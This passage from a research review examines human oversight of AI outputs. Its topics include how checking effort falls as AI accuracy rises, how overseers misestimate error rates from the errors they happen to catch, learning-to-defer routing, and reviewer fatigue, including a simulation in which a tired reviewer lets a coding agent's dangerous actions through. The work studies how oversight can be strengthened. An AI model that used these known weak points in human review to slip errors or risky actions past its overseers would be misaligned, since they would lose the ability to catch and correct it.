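A less attentive person might still produce better results with a better AI because there are fewer errors to catch. This happened in the experiment at the highest accuracy, 99 percent, where recruiters spent no more time than those without AI and made by far the most correct decisions. But recruiters with the 85 percent AI made no more correct decisions than those with the 75 percent AI.

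Collins draws a harsher conclusion. The 85 percent AI would have scored 85 percent on its own, so the recruiters' changes lowered its score by more than ten points. Recruiters also lowered the 99 percent AI's score by about 14 points and left the 75 percent AI's roughly unchanged. On this reading, they were too vigilant and overruled good advice too often, a kind of mistake that most of the models leave out.

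Combining the figures for agreement and correct decisions gives a rough estimate of how many AI errors the recruiters caught. Per 100 applications, with the 85 percent AI, they would have corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overturned about 18 of its correct recommendations. With the 75 percent AI, they would have corrected 24 of its 25 errors and overturned 23 of its correct recommendations. Catching 24 of 25 errors is hard to believe of people who got only 72 percent right on their own, so the measure of following the AI may not match the interview decisions exactly. Estimating the catch rate, q(e), from that measure would be unwise.

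Overruling an AI is not good evidence that someone checked its advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who worried about how they looked to others followed AI advice less. They knew the advice was 85 percent accurate, but the answers they replaced it with were right about 25 percent of the time. They spent no more time on these decisions than other participants did.

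The recruiters' experiment also doesn't settle whether employers should remove the human. The recruiters had to judge one measurable skill from a file, with no private knowledge of the applicants. In real hiring, a person may know things the AI doesn't, which would make their attention more valuable.

### Newer measurements of checking

Recent experiments tend to vary the AI's accuracy or measure how closely people check its work, but not both. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of the diagrams it drew. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but the experiment did not measure how closely they inspected its work.

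*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varies the stated error rate and counts checks, but its reviewer is an AI model, so the results may not carry over to people. The reviewer could look up the figures in a draft, and nine lookups covered every line. Its prompt said that each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and saved time on average once the chance of an error exceeded 27/600, or 4.5 percent. In 96 percent of reviews, the model made either no lookups or all nine, and it switched between the two at a stated error rate somewhere between 2 and 5 percent. Checking fell as accuracy rose, as predicted, but in a single drop rather than the gradual decline of the running example.

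Direct measurements of people mainly show how hard effort is to observe. In Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch's *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), participants searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a fairly reliable robot had inspected the boards. Both groups searched nearly the whole surface of each board without rushing. But participants who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those who worked alone found 4.2. The participants paired with the robot had apparently looked at the right places with less attention, which measurements of search time and area would not reveal.

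Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded the gaze, clicks and keystrokes of 36 people working with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a defect that the automated checks missed, and some visibly failed the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often overlooked the other defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, so they would have looked diligent by a simple count of their actions.

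Evidence from real work is even harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in earlier reviews to 36.8 percent in later ones. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so a general drift towards leniency is an unlikely explanation.

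Yu and colleagues lean towards habit as the cause, because they expect a reviewer whose trust is justified to approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. In the game-theoretic models, however, justified trust also reduces effort. Better code would also leave reviewers with less to comment on, and the study does not directly measure code quality.

### Choice, fatigue or the limits of attention

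People may check less because they have decided it isn't worth the effort, because they are tired, or because they can't stay alert for errors that rarely appear. If they are choosing to check less, their checking should change as soon as the stakes or the AI's stated accuracy change, even late in a session. If they are tired, it should decline with time on the task and recover after a break. If the limit is attention, they will probably keep missing errors however large the penalty for each miss.

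Fatigue can't fully explain the difference in time in Dell'Acqua's experiment, because every group judged the same number of applications. The slowest group sped up, with its extra time falling from 12.5 seconds in the first half of the scored applications to 7.8 in the second, but its accuracy held steady. The results on time, at least, are consistent with people choosing how much effort to make.

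In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied how much work it took to flag an AI's error. They had 2,784 people review ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants randomly assigned to supply the right number whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Ten items leave little time for fatigue, and random assignment makes a difference in ability unlikely, so these participants were evidently saving themselves work. However, they may have checked just as carefully and chosen not to flag some of the errors they noticed.

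Results from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that ability is not the main obstacle to fixing defects in programming. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The numbers are small, and the visible failure may have taught people what to look for as well as making them more alert. In separate interviews with 12 regular users of AI, some described deciding not to check work that didn't matter much. Others didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as when one user's AI cited an article that did not exist. It is hard to call an unnoticed lapse a best response, even if it saves effort just as a deliberate decision does.

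In the models, only the product of error rate and stake matters, so someone facing a 10 percent error rate and a $1 loss per missed error should check exactly as hard as someone facing 5 percent and $2. A stricter experiment could vary both and announce a new error rate halfway through. A sudden change in effort at the announcement would suggest choice, while a steady decline under every combination would suggest fatigue. Dell'Acqua varied the accuracy but offered everyone the same bonus. Beck and colleagues varied both a bonus and the accuracy of the first three suggestions, but left participants to judge the AI's accuracy for themselves.

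## How overseers learn, or fail to learn, how accurate the AI is

Dell'Acqua told his recruiters how accurate their AI was. Most overseers have to work this out for themselves, largely from the errors they notice, and how many they notice depends on how hard they check.

### Learning from observed errors

Bayes' rule gives the standard for how far a belief should move when new evidence arrives. Suppose the overseer holds her starting belief as firmly as if she had already seen n₀ outputs, a share p₀ of them wrong. After n more outputs with k errors, her estimate of the error rate should be

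(n₀ × p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n).

For example, a new overseer expects 20 percent errors, as firmly as if she had seen 2 errors in 10 outputs. If the next output is wrong, her estimate rises to 3/11, or 27 percent, and if it is right, her estimate falls to 2/11, or 18 percent. After 20 outputs with one error, her estimate is 3/30, or 10 percent. In the running example, effort is twice the perceived error rate, so hers falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A colleague who also starts at 20 percent, but as firmly as if he had seen 20 errors in 100 outputs, lowers his estimate only to 21/120, or 17.5 percent, on the same evidence, and his effort only to 0.35.

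### Errors that nobody looks for

The formula assumes that the overseer finds out whether each output was right. An overseer who checks lightly doesn't, because the errors she misses look the same to her as correct outputs.

In the running example, the AI errs 10 percent of the time and the overseer starts with the right belief, so her effort is 0.2 and she catches a fifth of the errors. She therefore notices errors in 2 percent of outputs. If she mistakes 2 percent for the AI's error rate, she cuts her effort to 0.04 and then notices errors in only 0.4 percent of outputs.

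| Perceived error rate | Effort | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 20 | 80 |
| 2% | 0.04 | 4 | 96 |
| 0.4% | 0.008 | about 1 | about 99 |

By the third round she has almost stopped checking, although the AI has not improved. Each round multiplies her estimate by 2p, here 0.2. For a stake of S, the multiplier is p × S/5. It is below 1, and the estimate spirals down, exactly when a fully informed overseer would choose less than full effort. Someone with a stake of 50 would check this AI's outputs fully and so keep the right estimate.

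A longer memory slows the decline in the overseer's estimate but doesn't stop it. If she gives her initial estimate of 10 percent as much weight as 1,000 observed outputs, it falls to 6 percent after 1,000 new outputs and to 4.4 percent after another 1,000.

She can avoid the mistake by dividing the error rate she observes by the fraction of errors she catches. If she notices errors in 2 percent of outputs and catches 20 percent of errors, she estimates a true error rate of 10 percent and keeps her effort the same. But she has to know what fraction she catches, which depends on how many errors she misses. If she believes she catches half of all errors, she estimates an error rate of only 4 percent. Chance can also mislead her, because at this level of effort she has a 13 percent probability of catching no errors in 100 outputs. If she relied on those outputs alone, she would estimate an error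 rate of zero and stop checking, and she would then have no way to discover the mistake from her own work.

Overseers may doubt an AI's answers without losing trust in the AI. In two experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback were harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones. Yet those whose assistant made false claims trusted it as much at the end as others trusted a helpful one. The paper suggests that people may need outside confirmation of their doubts about an answer before they start to doubt its source.

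To break the spiral, the overseer needs signals that reach her whether or not she checked, such as customer complaints, loan defaults, returning patients and software crashes. Suppose that in the illustration one missed error in ten leads to a complaint, and she adds complaints to the errors she catches. Her estimate of the error rate then stops falling at about 1.2 percent, and her effort at only 0.024. If half of the missed errors lead to complaints, her estimate settles at 5.6 percent and her effort at 0.11. Complaints keep her from stopping checks altogether, but her estimate reaches the true rate only if every missed error produces one. A colleague who thoroughly checks a random sample of outputs would give her a better estimate, because the sample doesn't depend on her effort or on who complains.

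### A better machine that never earns trust

Feedback can also depend on what the overseer decides. A doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient needed it, but one who sends the patient home may never find out. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a decision-maker in this position. For each patient, the doctor forms her own opinion, sees a machine's recommendation, and orders a biopsy if the patient is likely enough to need one. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is.

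*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a doctor who uses her own opinion and a machine's recommendation to decide whether to order a biopsy. When the two disagree, she follows the machine if she trusts it enough and her own opinion if she distrusts it enough. At intermediate levels of trust, she orders a biopsy either only when both favour one or whenever at least one does, depending on their accuracy and the stakes. She updates her belief about the machine only after a biopsy, a limitation the paper calls verification bias.

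Whether the overseer learns the machine's accuracy depends on how many patients need a biopsy. If few do and the machine is better than she is, her belief about it keeps fluctuating. If many do and the machine is worse, she may end up convinced that it is better.

In an invented example, the better machine recommends a biopsy for 90 percent of the patients who need one and 10 percent of those who don't. The worse machine does so for 70 and 30 percent, and the doctor for 80 and 20 percent. The formulas in the paper's appendix then give limits of about 33 and 65 percent for the share of patients who need a biopsy. If the share is 33 percent or less, the doctor never settles on the belief that she has the better machine, even when she does. If it is more than 65 percent, she can settle on that belief when she has the worse one. Between these limits, she identifies either machine correctly in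 the long run.

Suppose that 20 patients in 100 need a biopsy. The better machine recommends 18 necessary biopsies and 8 unnecessary ones, and while the doctor follows it, the results of these 26 biopsies are her only evidence of its accuracy. Each necessary biopsy multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, but each unnecessary one cuts them to a third. Over 100 patients the odds would fall about seventyfold, so she would stop following the machine well before then. The machine also correctly advises against a biopsy for 72 patients, compared with 56 for the worse machine, but she never verifies those cases.

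Once she distrusts the machine, she orders biopsies on her own judgement, including for some patients the machine would have sent home. The results now test its negative recommendations too. The machine does well, so her trust returns and the cycle starts again.

If 70 patients in 100 need a biopsy, the worse machine recommends 49 necessary biopsies and 9 unnecessary ones. While she follows it, her odds that it is the better type rise about elevenfold, because the 21 patients it misses go home and those errors never count against it. If she had distrusted it at first, the biopsies she ordered herself would have tended to confirm her distrust. Her final belief therefore depends on her initial belief and on early luck.

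Both failures happen only if she learns nothing from patients who had no biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she always eventually learns which type of machine she has if she also applies Bayes' rule to those cases, using the pattern of agreement between her opinion and the machine's. She also learns this if she sees every outcome. But to learn from agreement, she has to know her own accuracy, as does the overseer who divides by her catch rate. In this model she also has to know how accurate each type of machine would be.

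Some mistrust can help. In the illustration with 70 patients, a doctor who overweights each of the machine's visible mistakes by about a quarter never ends up trusting the worse machine. But when 20 patients in 100 need a biopsy, a doctor who gives mistakes slightly more than twice their proper weight permanently rejects the better machine.

*Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press release from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, contrasts this result with algorithm aversion, the idea that people override machines because they inherently mistrust them. The model shows that constant overriding can arise without such mistrust, but it contains no data on real doctors, so it can't show how often this happens. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that repeated use alone can't fix the problem, because people see only the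 outcomes of the decisions they make. It adds that AI may improve faster than workers can update their beliefs about it.

### How far people move their beliefs

People may learn slowly even when they see every outcome. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on three tasks of ten trials each, in varying order. The AI was right 30 percent of the time when looking for grammatical errors, 60 percent when planning a trip and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. In each trial, participants either accepted the AI's answer or gave their own. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

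Participants carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task rating the AI ten points higher than another participant did started the next task rating it three to four points higher. In the running example, an overseer to whom the AI seemed 95 percent accurate rather than 75 percent in one task would start the next with effort 0.12 to 0.16 lower. Participants who were more willing to trust automation in general also gave higher initial ratings, by about eight points for each extra point on a five-point scale of that willingness.

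Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark. This seems too strict, because participants used the same AI for each task, and they may reasonably expect less of it at one task after it fails at another. The result is still a warning for oversight, since overseers can trust an AI too much to check contracts because it writes fluent emails.

Within a task, participants moved their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. The benchmark accounted for how firmly people held their starting beliefs, which the researchers inferred by asking what they would think after one correct or one incorrect answer. For example, an overseer who expects errors 20 percent of the time and should raise that estimate to 27 percent after seeing one would raise it to just under 24 percent.

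*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines individual answers in the same data, and its results change how to interpret "half." From one trial to the next, 67.3 percent of answers didn't change at all. Among those that did, the average adjustment was about 95 percent of the Bayesian one. So participants mostly left their estimate alone and occasionally made a nearly full correction, more often when an outcome differed sharply from what they expected. An overseer of this kind might keep the same effort through a long run of small surprises and then change it abruptly.

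This second figure should be read with caution because it leaves out every occasion when people should have adjusted and didn't. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the person's belief stayed the same, since someone who moves from 80 to 81 percent may not bother to shift the slider. The experiment measured whether people used the AI's answer, not how closely they examined it, so the link from these beliefs to checking is an inference.

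Giving overseers information about the AI doesn't necessarily fix slow learning. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied how people use AI recommendations about whether someone is over 21. Participants who received extra information put the AI's overall accuracy at 68.2 percent on average, and the others put it at 67.0 percent. The information did improve their estimate of how often the AI was right when it judged someone to be over 21. The true figure was 73.3 percent, which informed participants put at 70.9 percent and uninformed ones at 65.1 percent. But overall, the two groups responded to the AI's recommendations in much the same way. Overseers may learn more from striking errors than from general information, since *Learning to Trust* (2026) finds that people learn most from the most revealing outcomes, such as a mistake by a highly confident AI.

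### When the outcome comes late

Later outcomes can correct an overseer's estimate only if she traces them to the right source. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval game. Players made up to seven decisions about how to divide five aircraft between attack and defence. They had one AI adviser for each side of the battle and saw the final score only at the end. The analysis covers 26 players, who each played six games.

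The advice was imperfect, so players could gain by learning when to ignore it. Those who sent their defending aircraft out late and gradually tended to score better, and the timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defence strategy. They were less likely to switch after a good game (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

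The behaviour is consistent with that account but doesn't establish it. The researchers inferred whom players blamed from the players' next decisions, but a player might hold aircraft back after a loss simply out of caution. No group received immediate feedback on each decision, so the experiment can't show that the delay caused the mistake. All players could follow a running score during the game. Bad results were also more common in harder games, and the difficulty changed from one game to the next.

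When a customer complains about a decision made three weeks earlier, the fault may lie with the AI, the data it received or the person who approved its output. If the overseer blames the data for an AI error, she won't raise her estimate of the AI's error rate. Records of what the AI proposed and what the overseer changed would help her learn more from late outcomes.

### Habits of checking

People learn from experience both how accurate the AI seems and how tiresome it is to check. Hila models a user who moves between five strategies, ranging from working through the AI's reasoning independently to accepting its output by default. Three signals drive the changes: trust in the AI's competence, the errors the user detects and the perceived burden of verification. The next strategy also depends on the current one, past experience and the type of user.

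Hila predicts three long-run patterns. Users who want to understand a subject delegate more as their trust grows, then delegate less when they discover errors. Users who mainly want to produce a lot come to accept almost everything, and because they look for few errors, they are slow to discover the ones that would change their minds. Hila calls this pattern throughput lock-in, and it closely resembles the spiral in the illustration. Cautious users start by verifying everything and end up checking mainly when the stakes are high.

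Hila describes a population's choice between careful and careless use of AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody did. The possible outcomes are general lock-in, a mixture in which a minority keeps verifying, and widespread checking under institutional rules. In the equation for lock-in, the benefit of delegating is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a gain r for each other person who delegates. Quality eventually falls as more people delegate, but delegating still becomes more attractive to each of them as long as r exceeds the loss of quality per unit of effort. People may therefore keep delegating while the results get worse.

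Much of this is formal vocabulary rather than a working model. Hila doesn't specify the rule that turns the three signals into a change of strategy, so the equations can't predict which pattern a given user will reach or how many errors it would take for them to leave it. Detected error is an input to the rule, but Hila gives no formula for how it depends on the user's own checking, even though the account of throughput lock-in relies on that link. The typical paths are plausible sketches, but Hila doesn't test them with data or simulations.

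*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population whose members learn from one another. When people see others using AI output without verifying it, they may verify less too. Adding connections between people made their levels of trust more alike but didn't by itself change the average. In the settings tested, verification didn't collapse if it took little effort and remained visible to others. The simulation holds the AI's quality constant and simplifies verification, and the paper presents its results as hypotheses. It proposes a field experiment that would vary whether colleagues can see each other verify and measure how often they do so.

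## How the AI decides what to hand over

The AI side also has a best response, which is to consult an overseer less often if they check badly. The basic learning-to-defer rule compares the human's accuracy with the AI's but leaves out the cost of a review. According to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee.

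When the overseer reviews the AI's output, the gain depends on how likely that output is to be wrong and how likely the overseer is to catch the error. Let p(x) be the AI's error rate on cases like x, L the organisation's loss from an error and c the cost of a review. The system should hand over the case if

p(x) × q × L > c.

Suppose an error costs 50 and a review costs 3. If the overseer catches 60 percent of errors, the system should hand over every case where the AI has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the overseer catches only 20 percent, the cut-off rises to 30 percent. When the human decides the case alone instead of reviewing the AI's output, the system should hand it over at these costs only if the human is at least six percentage points more likely to be right than the AI.

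*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) gives an early version of this approach. A planner with a fixed budget of human effort decides which cases to leave to an algorithm and how much effort to spend on each of the others. The paper tests the idea on photographs of the retina used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors on about 5.5 percent of the images and the algorithm on about 4 percent, but dividing the images well between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5 percent. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40 percent of the images. Leaving such images to the algorithm freed doctors' time, so several doctors could look at each remaining image.

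In this formulation, human error depends on effort, but the planner sets that effort, for instance by choosing how many doctors review each image. The planner can't control how carefully each doctor looks.

### Experts whose accuracy changes

The standard method assumes that human accuracy is fixed because its training data include the expert's recorded answer to each case, and those answers stay the same whichever handover rule is used. The rule only affects which of them count. If a radiologist misread a scan in the data, the method treats her as misreading it whether the rule sends her 10 scans a day or 200, and whether 1 percent of them show disease or 30 percent.

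Mou and colleagues' policy tracks an expert's changing accuracy using the current case and whether the expert was right on the last case whose outcome the system observed. They tested it on an image-sorting task with three simulated experts, whose accuracy rose and fell like that of real annotators. The team's accuracy was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points higher than with the standard method, and the gain was largest for an annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply after 30 of the 50 images. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

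Most of the improvement came from learning when experts' performance usually declines. Withholding all feedback about the expert's correctness lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when an expert didn't follow the usual pattern, but the system gets it only on cases it hands over. If it has nearly stopped consulting a tired expert, it won't detect that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing over a case to check for recovery.

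*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns while it works, with a pool of experts that changes from case to case. The system gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was right, so it experiments by making some choices at random. Its average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule of the type studied, but possibly slowly. The general guarantee is a limit on this gap that shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so cutting the gap to a tenth could take a thousand times as many. The guarantee holds however the experts' reliability changes over time, provided the changes don't depend on the system's random choices. It therefore doesn't cover an expert who grows careless because the system rarely consults her.

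The AI's own accuracy can be just as hard to learn. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system gets feedback only on the cases it hands over, so a few lucky early reviews can lead it to accept every later answer that the language model gives with the same confidence. The paper's remedy is to assume the model is about as inaccurate as the evidence reasonably allows, so the system keeps asking for reviews until it has good grounds to stop.

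An AI can track changes in an expert without anticipating how its own decisions will affect the expert. A system that sends fewer scans to a tired radiologist is responding sensibly, but it may have caused her tiredness by sending her 80 scans before lunch.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models how a human's accuracy changes with the number of cases the system hands over. Accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 90 percent, peaks at 100 and then falls towards 70. The system learns by trial and error in simulation that handing over a case now will make the human less accurate later, so it can reserve the human for cases where the AI is weak. It was more accurate than the rival methods at every level of automation on four sets of images.

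These tests used simulated humans whose fatigue curves had the same general form in training and testing. Their errors depended on workload but not on how hard an image was. More importantly for oversight, each case affected the simulated humans only by tiring them, and every case tired them equally. Real overseers may also adjust their effort to how many errors they expect to find, and the handover rule changes that number.

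### How routing changes effort

In the running example, the overseer's best effort is twice the error rate among the items they review. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 outputs, 70 of them wrong, and flags 200 that contain 60 of the errors. If the overseer reviews all 1,000 without seeing the flags, the error rate is 7 percent and effort is 0.14, so they catch about 10 errors and miss about 60. If they review only the flagged items, the error rate is 30 percent and effort rises to 0.6, so they catch 36 errors and miss 24. With the 10 errors in the unflagged items, 34 remain, compared with about 60 when the overseer reviews everything.

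A narrower selection can do even better, up to a point. Suppose the 100 most suspicious outputs contain 45 errors and the 50 most suspicious contain 30.

| Items the overseer reviews | Error rate among them | Effort | Errors caught | Errors left in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, without flags | 7% | 0.14 | 10 | 60 |
| 200 most suspicious | 30% | 0.6 | 36 | 34 |
| 100 most suspicious | 45% | 0.9 | 40 or 41 | 29 or 30 |
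| 50 most suspicious | 60% | 1.0 | 30 | 40 |

If the AI hands over 100 items instead of 200, the overseer no longer sees 15 errors they might have caught, but they check the remaining items carefully enough to catch more errors overall. Cutting the number to 50 removes another 15 errors, and the overseer can hardly increase their effort any further to make up for them.

A designer who treats the catch rate as fixed will get these comparisons wrong whether the rate is measured under full review or on flagged items. If the designer measures 14 percent under full review, they would expect the overseer to catch only 8 of the 60 flagged errors, so routing would appear to save work but let through one or two extra errors. If they measure 60 percent on flagged items, they would expect sending the overseer everything to leave only 28 errors, when it would really leave 60.

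Routing can make the overseer's job harder. In the example, the total cost of effort rises from 49 to 180, because checking 200 items carefully is more burdensome than glancing at 1,000. An overseer who answers for every missed error would still prefer the flags, because the expected loss from errors falls by more than the cost of effort rises.

The gain also depends on what the overseer believes. An overseer who saw all 1,000 items and knew which were flagged and the true error rate in each group would put 0.6 effort into the flagged items and 0.025 into the others, and would also leave about 34 errors. In this model, the improvement comes from knowing where the errors are, and withholding the other 800 items adds almost nothing. An overseer who receives 200 items but still expects 7 percent of them to be wrong would put in only 0.14 effort and leave about 62 errors.

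### Measuring the response instead of modelling it

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows how to design a policy this way without a model of the overseer's beliefs, biases or effort, under a fairly simple assumption. The details here follow the paper's August 2026 revision.

They consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a probability x that it is, and these probabilities are calibrated, which means that 70 percent of the statements rated at 70 percent really are true. Let V(x) be the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see the assessment x. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. To maximise accuracy when people see the exact assessment, the system should therefore hand over a case if

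V(x) > max(x, 1 − x).

The assumption is that a message from the AI affects people's accuracy only through the probability it implies. A vague message such as "likely true" might cover equal numbers of statements rated at 60 and 80 percent. People who receive it should be right as often as people who see "70 percent", or V(0.7) of the time. An experimenter can measure V by showing people the AI's exact assessments, then use it to predict their accuracy under any other combination of messages and automation. V already includes the combined effect of any laziness, overconfidence or distrust of the AI on people's accuracy, so the designer doesn't need to know how much each contributes.

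The shape of V also indicates how much information the AI should reveal. If V curves upwards, with accuracy lowest in the middle and rising faster towards the ends, vague messages reduce accuracy because they replace clear assessments with middling ones. If confident assessments reduced people's effort enough to make part of V curve downwards, a vaguer message could work better.

To measure V, the researchers paid 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, based on Wikipedia material. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20. The AI assessments came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, without internet access. Participants were right 73.5 percent of the time and the AI 73.3 percent. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50 percent, participants were right 62 percent of the time and the AI only 50 percent. When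 its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to follow it.

If people combined the AI's assessment correctly with their own knowledge, they would never do worse than the AI on average, so accuracy alone would give no reason to automate anything. But the participants trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50 percent. However, the reduced effort had little effect on accuracy, and V still curved upwards.

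According to these estimates, the best policy is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and hand the uncertain ones to humans with the AI's full assessment. The researchers tested this policy and several others on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each. The times in the table are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

| Policy | Accuracy expected from first stage | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
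|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide everything, with the assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 s |

The recommended policy was 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide everything with the AI's help, and took less than half the time. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so the people contributed something. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing who decides each case, because showing people the assessment on uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

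The predictions matched the results well, although people without the AI's assessment did somewhat better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think that statements the AI finds easy are probably a little easier for people too, which would violate the assumption slightly. Predictions that ignored people's reactions would have been less accurate. In a version with three coarse messages, participants were right 73 percent of the time when the AI leaned towards false, while their accuracy on the same kind of statement without AI help would have suggested 61 percent.

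These results come from one task, at one rate of pay, in short sessions where participants saw the correct answer after every statement. V could shift if the stakes changed or if people spent months working only on uncertain cases. The best policy also depends on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues combined V with assessments from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, and estimated that the best policy would still hand over a substantial, though much smaller, share of cases. That policy would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given assessment from the better model as they did to the same assessment from GPT-4o.

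### When reviewers are scarce

V(x) also leaves out how many cases a person has already handled. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires while approving or blocking a coding agent's actions. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, the reviewer's capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, it reaches 20 percent by the 65th review.

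Turan applied this model to 125 actions, which a language model and a set of fixed rules had scored for risk. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64 percent reduced this to 42 percent, even though the system approved some dangerous actions without review. With a capacity of 50, the safest share to send was 72 percent, which reduced the share of dangerous actions that got through from 39 percent to 22 percent.

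As Turan says, this is a result about the model, not about people. It follows from the assumed fatigue, and nobody fitted the rate of decline to real reviewers. It also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, sending the others afterwards could only help in this model, since even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five and automatic approval catches none. But a coding agent's requests arrive one at a time, so the reviewer can't take the riskiest ones first.

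Fatigue and dilution are both reasons to send an overseer fewer cases, but they have different remedies. A break or a second reviewer would help Turan's tired reviewer, but not the overseer in the running example, who puts little effort into checking 1,000 unsorted outputs because only 7 percent of them are wrong.

Reviewers may also be too few to keep up. Many versions of learning to defer charge a fixed price per review, which suits a company that can always buy more of them. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) instead derives the cost of limited human capacity from the delays that reviews cause. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* also makes the cost of a handover depend on the queue. If a reviewer finishes a case in any given round with probability μ, and each waiting case costs h per round, then clearing a queue of b cases costs on average

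h × b × (b + 1) / (2μ).

With μ = 0.5 and h = 1, clearing a single case costs 2, but adding a fifth case to a queue of four costs another 10. Suppose no further cases arrive, an error costs 50, a review costs 3 and the reviewer never makes mistakes. The system should then hand over cases with more than a 10 percent chance of error when the queue is empty, and more than a 26 percent chance when four cases are waiting.

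The AI's reliability can also change. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) studies a system whose risk scores sometimes become less trustworthy, for example because fraudsters have changed their methods. The best policy raises the cut-off for human review as the queue grows and lowers it when the AI becomes less reliable. These adjustments conflict because an unreliable AI sends more cases to review, which lengthens the queue.

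Beyond a certain load, no policy can both maintain the safety standard and keep the queue from growing without limit. Suppose a company processes 1,000 payments an hour and its fraud team can review 60 of them. If the safety standard normally requires people to review 4 percent of payments, or 40 an hour, the team can easily keep up. If the AI gets worse and the standard requires 8 percent, the team receives 80 an hour and the backlog grows by 20 an hour. A better cut-off can't solve this, so the company has to hire reviewers, repair the AI or accept more errors.

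In Wang and Rachev's model, reviewers work at the same speed and with the same care however long the queue is. If real reviewers skim under pressure, they will clear the backlog sooner but catch fewer errors, just when the AI is making more of them. A company that monitors only queue length could then mistake careless reviewing for a recovery.

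## Where the two responses meet

A small model can combine the overseer's best effort with the AI side's best delegation policy and show where the two agree.

Let the AI system rank its outputs from most to least uncertain, and let x be a case's place in the ranking, from 0 to 1. The case at place x is wrong with probability 0.5 × (1 − x), so the most uncertain case is wrong half the time and the most certain one never. A policy that hands over a share d of the cases sends everything from the top of the ranking down to place d. On average, those cases are wrong with probability 0.5 − 0.25d. The overseer doesn't see the ranking and knows only this average. In the running example, the best effort is twice the error rate, which gives

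e = 1 − 0.5d.

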